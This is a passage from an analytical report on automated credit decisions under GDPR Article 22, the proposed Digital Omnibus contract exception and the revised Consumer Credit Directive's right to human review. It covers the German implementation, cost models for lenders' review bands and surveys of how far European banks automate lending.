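| Rule | Lender that would refuse 3,000 applicants, 90 of whom would ask for review | Credit bureau whose score decides the loan |
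|---|---|---|
| Article 22, strict reading of "necessary" | People examine 3,000 refusals | Needs consent or a law |
| Article 22 with the Commission's clause | People examine 90 | Needs consent or a law |
| British Act | People examine 90 | May score automatically, with safeguards |

The British rule and the Commission's clause have almost the same effect on lenders. They differ more for organisations that have no contract with the people they assess, such as credit bureaus. In the EU, these organisations would continue to need explicit consent or legal authorisation, so the prohibition would still have some effect.

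### Whether the contract exception should be wider

Business groups mostly defend the Omnibus in general terms. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a statement by European tech associations, argues that simpler, more consistent rules would let companies spend less time on compliance and more on growing. Agence Europe's *Michael McGrath criticises EU27's lack of ambition on simplification* reports that McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for data protection, blamed the member states for weakening the GDPR part of the package.

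A more specific argument for the clause is that it would end the uncertainty about necessity. Today a lender can't be sure whether a court will ask about its 3,000 refusals or its 9,000 applications, and two careful lenders with the same software may reach opposite conclusions about whether they need loan officers. The clause would also let lenders offer quick decisions on small loans without proving that each product would fail if people reviewed the refusals.

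A wider exception might benefit applicants. Lenders would have less reason to hire token reviewers to escape the prohibition, so more applicants would keep their right to a review on request.

But this argument holds only if the alternative is a token reviewer. In the example, a competent loan officer could examine every refusal for €7.50 per approved loan, and would help applicants who never find out that they could have asked for a review. The clause would remove the legal reason to employ her, or reviewers like her in any industry where firms deal with people through contracts, including insurance, housing, recruitment and platform work, whatever the stakes and however cheap the review.

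The clause would also weaken regulators. Uber could have argued that suspending drivers automatically was necessary to perform its contracts with them, and the fact that its staff could have checked each case first would no longer have counted against it. A regulator could still have penalised Uber for failing to inform drivers or to offer review on request, but penalising it for deciding without a person would have been much harder.

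Nobody has published a good estimate of how many decisions the change would affect. The Commission proposed the Omnibus without an impact assessment. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724, (EU) 2018/1725* (2026), a note of 1 June to the ambassadors, records that many governments repeatedly objected to this, especially where the GDPR was concerned. For the contract exception, an assessment would need to measure how many firms now employ reviewers because of Article 22, and how often those reviewers correct a wrong refusal. If either number is close to zero, the clause would do applicants little harm.

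Legislators could also widen the exception for approvals without widening it for refusals. German insurance law already makes a similar distinction. A lender could then approve applicants in seconds, as most of them want, but would still need a good reason to refuse anyone without a person reviewing the case. The Commission's proposed clause does not distinguish between approvals and refusals.

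## The right to human assessment in the revised Consumer Credit Directive

Under Article 22, an applicant can ask for a human reviewer only if software alone made the decision. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives borrowers a second right to human review, which they can use even if a loan officer refused them. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026.

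### Which credit the directive covers

The previous directive, from 2008, covered consumer credit between €200 and €75,000, according to *Consumer Credit Directive* (Hallak, 2023), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The new directive drops the lower limit and raises the upper one to €100,000. It covers overdraft facilities, ordinary instalment loans such as car loans, and most "buy now, pay later" credit, in which a finance company pays the shop and the customer repays the company over time, often without interest.

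The directive does not cover a shop that gives its own customers time to pay, provided that no third party provides the credit, the customer pays no interest or charges apart from limited late fees, and the whole price is due within 50 days. For large online sellers, the limit is 14 days, and they may not sell the debt to another firm. A large online retailer that gives customers 30 days to pay is therefore covered, even though a local furniture shop offering the same terms would be exempt.

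Countries may waive some of the rules on advertising and contract information for loans under €200 and for interest-free credit, but not Article 18, which contains the right to human review. If a lender's software refuses a shopper instalments for €200 headphones, she has the same right to human review as the car buyer.

Mortgages are outside the directive because an older EU directive already regulates them. The directive also excludes unsecured loans for buying land or a building, but it covers loans to renovate a home, even above €100,000, if no property secures them. Countries may also exempt from Article 18 some non-profit lenders that serve only their own members. Contracts for a continuing supply, such as electricity paid for in monthly instalments, are not credit under the directive, so it would not have helped the Austrian customer whom Unsere Wasserkraft rejected within a minute.

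### What an applicant can request

Article 18(8) of the European Union directive applies when a lender's creditworthiness assessment, its check on whether an applicant is likely to repay, "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". If software plays a part in the assessment, the applicant can obtain human intervention from the lender, which consists of an explanation, a chance to state her view and a review.

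The lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the logic and risks of the automated processing and how the processing affected the decision. Recital 56 adds the main variables to this list. If the lender refused the car buyer because its software gave heavy weight to her two missed payments, a letter stating only that her score was too low would hardly be enough. The lender must give this explanation even when a credit bureau calculated the score, in which case it will have to get the information from the bureau or switch to scores it can explain.

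The applicant can also give the lender facts that the software did not have, for example that her employer paid her late. Recital 55 lists circumstances that a lender should consider, such as collateral or evidence that a loan for studies will lead to a higher income. But Article 18(3) bars health data and other sensitive data from the assessment. If she missed the payments because she was in hospital, the reviewer may, on a literal reading, have to ignore that reason. She would be safer telling the lender only that her income fell for two months and has since recovered.

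The review covers both the assessment and the separate decision on the loan. Under Article 18(6), a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower will probably repay as agreed. A loan officer therefore cannot approve a loan after a negative assessment unless she first finds an error or omission in it, such as a paid debt that the file lists as open. A positive assessment does not oblige the lender to lend, because recital 54 preserves its freedom of contract.

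The right also covers people whom the lender accepted. For example, a borrower who asked for €8,000 and got €5,000 could request a review. She risks little by doing so after signing, because the lender may not cancel the contract or worsen its terms on the ground that it assessed her incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information.

### What the lender has to disclose

Lenders must inform consumers of their rights under Article 18(8). When a lender refuses an application, Article 18(9) also requires it to tell the applicant without delay and, where relevant, direct her to debt advice. If the assessment is based on automated processing, the lender must tell her so and inform her of her right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

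Article 18(8) concerns assessments that "involve" automated processing, while Article 18(9) concerns those "based on" it. A lender whose staff do most of the work could argue that its assessment involves automated processing but is not based on it, and leave the right out of its refusal letters. Article 18(8) would still require the lender to inform applicants of the right, but does not specify when. The notice could therefore come in the documents people receive when they apply, where they are more likely to overlook it than in a refusal letter.

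### A lender whose staff really decide

Suppose a small bank has a loan officer decide every application. Its software retrieves a bureau score and calculates how much money the applicant has left each month. The officer then reads the payslips or tax returns, calls the applicant and makes up her own mind. She departs from the software's recommendation in 25% of cases. One day she refuses a self-employed plumber because his income fluctuates too much.

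The directive gives the plumber a right to human review because the bank used software in its assessment, even though the refusal was not solely automated and so falls outside Article 22. He can ask the bank to explain how the software's figures influenced the decision, and then to review the assessment and the refusal. Article 18 does not require a different person to carry out the review, so the officer could reconsider her own decision.

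The table compares the two rights for several kinds of refusal. Article 22 provides review on request only if one of its exceptions applies, because without an exception the automated refusal is unlawful.

| Refusal | Review on request under Article 22 | Review on request under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a car loan | Yes, if an exception applies | Yes |
| A loan officer refuses a car loan after her own study of the case and a bureau score | No | Yes |
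| A loan officer refuses a car loan using paper documents alone | No | No |
| Software refuses a mortgage | Yes, if an exception applies | No |
| Software refuses an electricity contract | Yes, if an exception applies | No |

It is unclear how little software is enough to trigger the right. On a literal reading, a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts is automated processing of personal data, and few lenders work without one. A lender could argue that the legislators were not thinking of spreadsheets, because recital 56 justifies the right by referring to AI systems that score people, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. But the same recital grants the right "whenever" the assessment involves automated processing, so very few lenders will fit the third row of the table.

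The broad trigger also makes token reviewers pointless, because under the directive the applicant keeps her rights however much or little those people do.

For the same reason, however, the directive gives a lender no incentive to keep good reviewers. If the plumber's bank dismissed its loan officers and let software refuse applicants, its duties under Article 18(8) would not change. Only the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR makes full automation legally risky.

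Lenders have only a weak argument that Article 18(8) removes this risk too. The paragraph takes automated assessment for granted and provides roughly the safeguards that Article 22 demands, so it could count as a law authorising automated decisions, which would let every consumer lender in the EU automate all its refusals. But Article 18(8) regulates automated assessments without permitting software to decide alone, and recital 30 leaves the GDPR unaffected. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, also concludes that the directive needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it.

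### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's June 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)347* (2023), already contained a right to human intervention "to review the decision", alongside separate rights to an explanation and to contest the result. In the final version, human intervention includes all three. An explanation that software writes and sends without human involvement might therefore not be enough, although the lender could point out that the explanation only has to come "from the creditor".

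The right to "contest" the assessment and the decision became a right to "request a review" of them. The opening words of Article 18(8) entitle the consumer to "request and obtain" human intervention, so a lender would find it hard to argue that it only has to accept a request for review.

The revised directive requires lenders to tell applicants they refuse about the right to human assessment if the decision was based on automated processing. The proposal would have required lenders to disclose the automated processing but not the right. An applicant who learns only that software was involved may well conclude that nothing can be done.

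The Commission proposed letting lenders grant credit despite a negative assessment in "specific and well justified circumstances", but according to Hallak, Parliament and the Council agreed in December 2022 that a negative assessment should rule out the loan. This protects people from debts they probably can't repay, but it also means that a reviewer can no longer make an exception for an unusual case. To approve the loan, the reviewer has to show that the applicant is likely to repay it.

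Parliament also wanted the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the supervision of EU banks, to develop guidelines on how lenders should carry out the assessment. Such guidelines could have set standards for human review. Article 18 as adopted contains no such mandate.

### What the directive does not require

Under the directive, a lender must provide human intervention only if the applicant requests it, and applicants usually learn of this right from the refusal. The directive does not require anyone to examine an application before the lender's software refuses it, and it sets no minimum share of cases that a person must review.

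The Directive does not appear to require human involvement in every creditworthiness assessment. The best argument that it does relies on Article 18(1), which requires a "thorough" assessment in the consumer's interest, and recital 53, under which lenders should check each consumer's creditworthiness individually. But Article 18(8) provides for human involvement only on request, which would make little sense if every thorough assessment already needed a person. Software can also carry out an individual check, since this means looking at the applicant's own income and debts.

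Article 18(11) restricts how lenders use credit bureaus, since an assessment may not rest exclusively on someone's credit history. A lender that refuses everyone below a certain bureau score without looking at income would have trouble complying. It could comply by adding income and expenses to its model.

The directive sets no deadline for the human review. A review that takes three weeks may still help a car buyer if the dealer keeps the car for her. But a shopper at an online checkout will have paid another way or given up within minutes, so for much "buy now, pay later" credit, a review can only help with the next purchase.

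Article 18 does not require the reviewer to hold a particular rank, to be senior to the person who made the decision, or to work in a different department. Recital 77 calls for lenders' staff to have adequate knowledge and competence, but this applies to everyone who works directly on consumer credit. A lender could assign reviews to a call centre, although a review by someone with no power to change the result would hardly count as a review.

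Member states have little freedom to add requirements to the right to human assessment. The directive aims at full harmonisation, which means that national law may not diverge from it on matters it harmonises. According to a committee report from the Bundestag, the German parliament, this in principle rules out both stricter and weaker consumer protection. A national duty to have a person examine every refusal would be open to this objection, because under the directive consumers have to request human assessment. A national deadline is easier to defend, since the directive has no rule on timing.

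A country could also demand more under the GDPR by making human review before a refusal one of the safeguards in a law that authorises automated decisions under Article 22.

### Germany's version

EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and had to apply the new rules a year later. France met the deadline with a government ordinance in September 2025. Germany adopted its law only on 12 May 2026. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) puts the right to human review into section 30(6) of the Federal Data Protection Act.

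The German text follows the directive closely, but gives the borrower a right to the review itself, not just a right to request one. The lender must inform the borrower of her rights once the automated processing is complete, whatever the outcome. The German definition of an ordinary consumer loan also has no €100,000 upper limit. Section 30 sets no deadline, minimum share of cases or rule on the reviewer's rank.

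A lender that refuses a mortgage after an automated credit check must tell the applicant about the automated processing, but section 30 gives a right to human review only for other consumer credit.

A lender commits an administrative offence if it fails to inform borrowers of the right, but not if it fails to carry out the review. Consumer associations can seek injunctions over either failure, because the law that lets them do so covers section 30. The same legislation forbids banks from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or share of applications they approve. A reviewer's bonus therefore does not depend on whether she reverses a refusal, though she may still hesitate to correct a colleague.

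The law's new section 37a, on scoring, matters more for the automated decision rate. It revives the plan that lapsed in 2025 and applies the GDPR's legal exception to firms that calculate scores or use them to decide about contracts. A German lender can now let software refuse applicants on the basis of a score without showing that automation is necessary for the contract. Like the lapsed bill, the section bans the scoring of minors and the use of certain data in scores, including age and sex.

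In return, section 37a(5) lets people contest a decision based on a score, state their view and obtain a decision by a natural person. This is stronger than the directive's right to a review, because a person must decide the case rather than just confirm that the software followed its rules. It also extends beyond consumer credit to mortgages and other contracts for which firms use scores. The section applies the GDPR's time limit, normally one month, to explanations of a score, but sets none for the human decision.

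The right to human review in Section 37a(5) also appears to depend on a request. Under the strict reading of the contract exception, Article 22 would have required German lenders to have a person examine most refusals before they took effect. Section 37a removes that requirement for refusals based on permitted scores. Although it gives applicants a better right to human review, it therefore removes the main legal reason for lenders to review refusals without being asked.

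The courts may not accept section 37a. It permits all scoring that meets its general conditions, and opponents could argue that this fixes the balance of interests in advance, which the SCHUFA judgment forbids. The government could answer that the ban on using certain data and the right to a human decision protect individuals sufficiently. It is also unclear whether applicants can demand a human decision from the credit bureau, because the right concerns decisions based on a score. A lender's refusal fits that description better than the bureau's calculation of the score.

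### Austria and Spain

A draft published by the Austrian Parliament would divide the rules between several laws, with the duties of banks in the Banking Act and those of credit intermediaries, such as loan brokers, in the Trade Act. Germany instead placed the right to human review in its data protection law, so the right applies to both banks and other lenders.

Spain has taken even longer to implement the directive. Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported on 6 October that the European Commission had given the country two months to adapt its law, and that the new guarantees for borrowers were not yet in force there. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private lenders, so until Spain implements it, an applicant refused by a loan officer there cannot use Article 18(8) to make the lender review the case, and an applicant refused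 by software has to rely on the GDPR.

### Lenders and consumer groups

Consumer groups have asked for stricter credit checks. *Faire Kreditvergabe ermöglichen* (2025), the response to the draft law from vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, proposes that lenders checking affordability assume customers will repay an overdraft within twelve months. Software can apply such a rule as easily as a person can, so the rule would change who gets credit without increasing human involvement in the decisions.

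More thorough checks also reduce privacy. *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung* (Damar-Blanken, Riechert and colleagues, 2024), a study the federation published, examines how Germany could implement the directive with both over-indebtedness and data protection in mind. These aims can conflict in a human review, because a reviewer who wants to correct a wrong score may need bank statements that the software never used.

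The German research institute iff (2026) expects the revised assessment to help make lending more careful and protect people from too much debt, because it involves closer attention to automated processes and puts more weight on the borrower's ability to repay. This is a different benefit from correcting wrongful refusals by software. A lender that checks borrowers' ability to repay more carefully may well refuse more people.

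Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, called for uniform implementation with as few national additions as possible. It objected to special German rules on loans for buying securities and on withdrawing from linked purchases. The same argument would apply to a German deadline for reviews, since a lender active in several countries would rather use the same procedure in all of them.

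Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, warns that the three safeguards may have a limited effect for consumers. One reason for doubt is that the reviewer works for the lender and applies the same lending policy, so she is more likely to correct a factual mistake than to question a cut-off that is too strict. Recital 88 would give borrowers access to out-of-court dispute resolution over credit assessments, where someone outside the lender could examine the case, but the applicant would also have to start that procedure herself.

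## How much review each way of organising lending produces

A lender chooses the width of its review band, but applicants decide whether to ask for a review. The number of cases that people examine depends on both. Suppose a lender receives *N* applications a year. A share *b* falls into the review band, where a loan officer decides. Software decides the rest and refuses a share *r* of them, and a share *q* of those refused applicants ask for a human review. (The letters *r* and *q* had other meanings in earlier formulas.) Then

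$$\text{reviews} = N\,[\,b + (1-b)\,r\,q\,]$$

The first term in the brackets gives standing review and the second gives review on request.

### Closing the review band

In an invented example, a lender receives 100,000 applications, and loan officers review the 15,000 (15%) that fall into the band, whether or not the applicant asks. Software decides the other 85,000 and refuses 25,500 (30%) of them. If 2% of the people it refuses ask for a review, that adds 510 reviews. About 97% of the 15,510 reviews are therefore standing reviews.

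If the lender closes the band and its software still refuses 30% of applicants, it will make 30,000 automatic refusals and receive 600 requests for review. It loses the band's 15,000 reviews and gains 90 from requests, while the share of decisions it automates rises from 85% to 100%. Requests would produce as many reviews as the band did only if half of the refused applicants asked for one.

The refusal rate would probably not stay at exactly 30%, because applications in the band are borderline and the outcome would depend on where the lender put its single cut-off. If the cut-off were at the top of the old band, software would also refuse all 15,000 borderline applicants, and requests would rise to 810. If it were at the bottom, software would approve them all, and requests would stay at 510. Either way, requests would replace only a small part of the standing review.

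In the original example, widening the band by one percentage point adds 994 reviews, while raising the request rate by one point adds 255. A campaign to tell applicants about their rights would have to raise the request rate by almost four points to add as many reviews as widening the band by one point.

The formula leaves out applicants whom a loan officer refused. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, they can also ask for a review if the lender's assessment involved software. If officers refuse half of the applications in the band and 2% of the refused applicants ask for a review, that adds 150 reviews.

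It also leaves out people who never get as far as applying. *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026), a study from the German research institute iff based on interviews with experts from banks and consumer advice centres, reports that banks occasionally refuse to advise someone, or break off the conversation, because the person's credit score is too low. A bank that counts only formal applications does not record these people as refused. They may have a right to a human review, but they are even less likely than other refused customers to realise it.

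### Who falls into the band

Some applicants are much more likely than others to land in a review band. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine a design in which people decide the cases that a model finds uncertain, without seeing its prediction. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the predicted probability that an applicant will default, then

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

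Entropy is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. The firm picks a threshold and sends every case at or above it to a person. With a threshold of 0.9, a person reviews applicants whose predicted risk of default is between about 32% and 68%.

A real lender would be unlikely to put its band there. If it loses money on loans with a default risk above 8%, it would clearly refuse an applicant at 40%, however uncertain it is whether she would repay. The borderline cases are applicants with a risk near 8%.

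Sargeant and colleagues' concern, however, applies wherever the band lies. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with short or patchy credit histories, often because lenders served them badly in the past. More people from these groups then go to manual review, where they wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can be unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. They consider it legally safer to show the loan officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, but leave open whether this leads to better decisions.

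Manual review delays an applicant by a few days if the software would have approved her loan in ten seconds, but it is her best chance of a loan if the software would have refused her. Suppose that a tenth of the lender's applicants have short credit histories and that 42% of them fall into the band, against 12% of everyone else. The average is still 15%, but this tenth receives 4,200 of the 15,000 standing reviews. Closing the band would therefore affect them far more than other applicants, whether it helped or harmed them.

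### When a lender sends a case to a person

To decide how wide to make the band, a lender can compare two ways of handling an application that its software would refuse. Sending it to a loan officer costs *c* and yields information worth *V* to the lender. Refusing it automatically costs nothing at first, but with probability *q* the applicant asks for a review, which costs *k*. The lender gains by sending the case to a person if

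$$V + qk > c$$

Information is worth something to the lender only if it can change the decision. *V* is therefore highest near the cut-off, where one payslip may change the outcome, and close to zero among the lowest scores. *V* also depends on what the officer is likely to find. According to Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, human advisers uncover debts that customers have overlooked, such as small instalment payments. Finding such a debt can prevent a bad loan that the lender's software would have approved, but it does not change the decision for an applicant the software would have refused.

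At the bottom of the range, then, *V* is about zero, and the lender's only possible reason to have someone review cases in advance is to avoid the cost of requested reviews. A requested review is likely to cost more than a routine one, because the reviewer must also read the applicant's arguments, explain how the software reached its result and write a reply. If it costs three times as much, the lender will prefer to review these cases in advance only when *q* exceeds one third.

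If a loan officer's 20-minute routine review costs €15 and a requested review costs €45, a request rate of 2% adds an expected €0.90 to the cost of each automatic refusal, or 6% of the cost of a routine review. Without a right to review, the lender would send a case to a person when the information gained was worth more than €15. With the right, the threshold falls to €14.10. The band of cases sent for routine review therefore widens only slightly, to include those where the information is worth between €14.10 and €15.

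The lender can also save money by keeping *q* low. If the link to the review form is hard to find, fewer applicants request a review, and the lender saves €45 for each request it avoids. A duty to tell refused applicants about their right makes this harder, but the lender still writes the letter that informs them.

The condition assumes that a refusal by a loan officer ends the matter. This is true under Article 22 of the GDPR if the officer had a real part in the decision, but under the Consumer Credit Directive she may only postpone the request. Let *s* be the probability that she refuses the applicant too, and suppose that people ask equally often after a human refusal. The lender then avoids a request only when she approves the loan, so the condition becomes

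$$V + (1-s)\,qk > c$$

For a hopeless application *s* is 1 and the request rate drops out, so the lender would save nothing by reviewing such cases before applicants ask, even if every refused applicant did ask. It might save a little in practice, since applicants who have already had a person explain the refusal may be less likely to ask for another review. But the directive weakens the lender's reason to review cases in advance, even though it gives more people a right to ask for a review.

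### What the risk of a fine adds

A lender that refuses people automatically without a valid exception also risks a fine. Having a loan officer examine one more application can reduce the cost of requests, but it does not remove this risk. If software still refuses 25,000 other applications, the lender is still breaking the law, although a regulator may consider the number of people affected when it sets the fine. The lender therefore has to compare the expected fine with the cost of examining every refusal.

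With the band closed, the example lender refuses 30,000 people a year. Having a loan officer review each case costs €15, or €450,000 a year in total. If each review yields information worth €5 on average and saves an expected €0.90 in later requests, the net cost is €273,000 a year. A lender that sees a 1% chance of a fine each year would pay this only to avoid a fine of more than €27.3 million.

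Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ describe a much smaller fine of €300,000, which the Berlin data protection authority imposed on a bank in May 2023. The bank's software had rejected a credit card application, and the bank would give only general information about the reasons. The authority penalised the bank for violations concerning transparency and the applicant's safeguards, not simply for deciding without a person. A fine of that size would justify examining every refusal only if the lender expected to be fined in at least nine years out of ten.

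The Dutch fine of almost €825 million against Uber would be large enough even if the chance of being fined were one in 3,000. But it is a poor guide to what a lender with 100,000 applications a year would pay, because regulators take a company's size into account. A lender may also fear a fine less than an order to change its whole process at short notice.

The expected fine also depends on how likely the lender's exception is to fail. If there is a 2% chance that a regulator investigates and a 50% chance that it then rejects the exception, the chance of both is 1%. If legislators make the exception certain to apply, the lender no longer risks a fine for deciding without a person, and only *V* and *qk* can justify a review. Doubt about the exceptions may therefore keep some reviewers employed, particularly at large banks that expect regulators to investigate them first.

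### Four ways to organise the work

The table compares four processes for the same 100,000 applications. The software would refuse 30% of all applications or, in processes with a band, 30% of those outside it. Loan officers refuse half of the applications in the band, and 2% of all refused applicants ask for a review under the directive. The last column counts only refusals, though approvals may need an exception too.

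| Process | Automated decision rate | Standing reviews | Reviews on request | Refusals that need an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves, people examine every likely refusal | 70% | 30,000 | Up to 600 | None |
| Software approves and refuses, people decide a middle band | 85% | 15,000 | 660 | 25,500 |
| Software decides everything | 100% | 0 | 600 | 30,000 |
| Software decides, staff sign each refusal unread | 100% | 0 (30,000 on paper) | 600 | 30,000 |

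Only the first process avoids the need for an exception. At 20 minutes per application, it takes 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time employees. This costs €6.43 for each of the 70,000 loans the software approves. But every application the officers see comes with a negative recommendation, so they may get used to confirming it. They also never see the loans the software wrongly approves, so a lender that worries mainly about bad loans would rather spend the same hours elsewhere.

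The three-way split has staff review the applications where they are most useful to the lender, but software still refuses the applicants with the lowest scores. If a court rejected the lender's claim to an exception, the lender would have made 25,500 unlawful refusals in a year, even though its staff carefully studied 15,000 applications in that time. Extending the band down to the lowest score would prevent this, but officers would then examine 40,500 applications, more than in the first process. The lender could reduce this number by letting software approve the upper part of the band.

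Full automation costs the example lender €27,000 a year for requested reviews, compared with about €255,000 for the three-way split. It is lawful only if an exception applies, such as being necessary for a contract. The Hamburg data protection authority accepts that necessity only in exceptional cases. Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy (2024) report in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* that the authority's one example was online platforms that have to give an immediate and binding answer. This example fits credit at an online checkout better than a car loan.

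A lender whose staff sign refusals without reading them needs the same exception as a lender that fully automates its decisions. At one minute per signature, the signing takes 500 hours a year and adds €22,500 to the lender's costs. Felz and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, read the SCHUFA judgment as making clear that such pro forma involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. The judgment concerned only the credit bureau's score, but the Hamburg authority drew much the same conclusion on the day of the ruling.

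A lender that understands the law has little reason to choose this process. If an exception applies, it can drop the signatures. If none applies, the signatures will help only as long as no regulator asks how long each one took. Perhaps more often, a lender sets up the first process in good faith and then gives its loan officers more and more applications until they have a minute for each, though it would still record 30,000 human decisions.

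### What European lenders do

Bank supervisors leave most of this choice to the banks. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks may automate credit decisions but should specify the products, customer groups and limits for which they allow it. The guidelines set no minimum share of applications that must go to a person.

The most detailed account of current practice comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises meetings held between May and August 2025 with 13 banks from nine countries. Ten of the 13 used artificial intelligence for credit scoring, and these ten made up about two-thirds of the large banks that had reported this use. The banks described their models as supporting human decisions, except for small retail loans. The summary says on one page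 that banks "sometimes" automate these loans and on another that they "often" do.

The ECB also charted nine banks' answers on human involvement in credit scoring. At four banks, the model supported the decision but did not make it. One bank had staff review the model's decisions, one had no person involved, and three gave other answers. Because the chart counts banks, it cannot be used to work out how many applications each bank decided automatically. A bank whose staff decide all its business loans may well automate most of its small consumer loans, which are far more numerous.

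The banks meant different things when they said their processes had a "human in the loop". In some cases, they meant only that someone would explain the credit decision if the customer asked. Such a bank belongs in the third row of the table of four processes, or even below it, because explaining a refusal involves less than reviewing it. A supervisor who counted banks with a human in the loop would therefore overestimate how common standing review is.

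The supervisors' article on the workshops, *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), warns against generalising from such a small sample. It reports that banks aim for more human validation when the risk is higher. This fits the lender's condition for sending a case to a person, since a mistake on a large loan costs more, which raises *V*. Banks are presumably thinking mostly of their own risk, not the applicant's.

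Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) also miss much automated lending. Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act treats logistic regression, a statistical method behind many credit scores, as AI. A lender could use a simple scorecard and a cut-off to refuse thousands of people a month without reporting any use of AI, while a lender with an advanced model could still have loan officers decide every case.

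The British figures have the same limitation. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) describes a survey of 118 firms, carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority. Firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey counted uses, so a system that sorts incoming emails counts the same as one that decides half a million loan applications. Operations and IT accounted for 22% of all uses and retail banking for only 11%.

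The two regulators published a new survey in October 2026 that included questions about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for steps such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to within a year. This suggests caution about new technology, but lenders can automatically refuse applicants who score below a fixed number without using an agent.

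Some evidence points to far more automation in small consumer loans. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ report that the regional court in Bayreuth, in its 2025 judgment against SCHUFA, found that banks regularly refuse applicants with poor scores without checking further. The court reasoned that reviewing each refusal is expensive and therefore uncommon in automated bulk lending. This was the court's understanding of the industry and not a measurement, but it fits the cost condition's prediction for low scores. Cetif, an Italian research centre, reports that banks can now fully automate a digital personal loan from application to approval, and that the fastest answers take 12 minutes. This describes what is possible, not how many loans are decided this way.

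*Credit decisions trend towards AI*, an article in the trade publication Banking Day, reports a lower figure. In a survey of ten countries, 24% of lenders had automated their credit risk decisions. The survey included Australia and New Zealand, so this is not a figure for Europe, and it is again a share of lenders rather than applications. If the largest lenders are the most automated, software would decide a much higher share of applications.

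The GDPR requires firms to tell people about solely automated decisions, but a bank's privacy notice need not state how many applications software decides. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ found that German banks regularly cite their "legitimate interest" in these notices as the reason they may use credit bureau data. A legitimate interest can justify using the data, but it is not one of the exceptions in Article 22. A customer who reads this still does not know whether a person will look at her application, or which exception the bank relies on if nobody does.

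### Changes since 2018

If Article 22 kept people involved in lending decisions, the share of credit applications decided without a person should have fallen, or risen more slowly, after the GDPR began to apply in 2018 or after the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. None of these surveys tracks that share, so they cannot show whether this happened.

Lenders kept adopting AI. Singh and colleagues report a strong increase in European banks' use of it between 2023 and 2024, including for credit scoring, so the SCHUFA judgment did not deter banks from using such models. In the British surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, though the regulators caution that the surveys differed in scope and in the firms they covered. Neither trend shows what happened to loan officers. A bank that replaces an old scorecard with a better model may leave its review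 band unchanged or narrow it because fewer cases are uncertain.

At the American platform Upstart, the fully automated share of loans rose sharply between 2021 and 2026. If a European lender with similar products had kept its share steady over the same years, that would be some evidence that the law had limited automation. A supervisor making this comparison would need to know how many applications each lender approved, and how many it refused, without human involvement each year. If the two were counted together, a lender that automated all its approvals and had people examine every refusal would look much like one that did the reverse.

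## How often people ask for human review, and what they get

Review on request helps only the people who ask for it. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive requires firms to count these requests, so a lender may be the only one that knows its request and reversal rates. Published counts exist for appeals against American health insurers and complaints to online platforms in the EU. Both settings differ from lending, but the counts give an idea of how widely the two rates can vary.

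### From a refusal to a request

A refused car buyer has to get through several steps before a person looks at her case. She has to learn that software decided, know that she can ask for a person, understand the refusal well enough to answer it, expect that a review might change it, and make the effort. If $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the shares of people who get past each step, the request rate is

$$q = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5$$

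About 3% of people ask for human review if half drop out at each step, and about 33% ask if a fifth drop out. A letter that told everyone about the automation and the right to review would raise $p_1$ and $p_2$ to 1, which would increase the request rate in the first case from 3% to 12.5%. The strict sequence is a simplification, since people can ask for a reviewer without understanding the refusal, but they will then have little to tell the reviewer.

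The GDPR requires firms to give notice of solely automated decisions when they collect people's data, so the car buyer sees the notice before she has anything to contest. The Consumer Credit Directive adds a notice with the refusal. Credit bureaus are even easier to overlook, because the applicant may never deal with them. According to the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, noyb coordinated requests by 2,440 people for their records and found that the bureau CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores, an average of over eleven per person. noyb says people often do not know that anyone uses their data for scoring. It campaigns against this kind of scoring, but its claim is plausible, since few people could probably have listed eleven occasions when someone had scored them.

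Many people also do not know their rights. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, cites a 2023 survey of insured adults about appeals to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In the survey, 40% believed they had a legal right to such an appeal, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had none. People may know more about complaining to the insurer itself, which is closer to what a refused borrower can do.

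### The explanation owed after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

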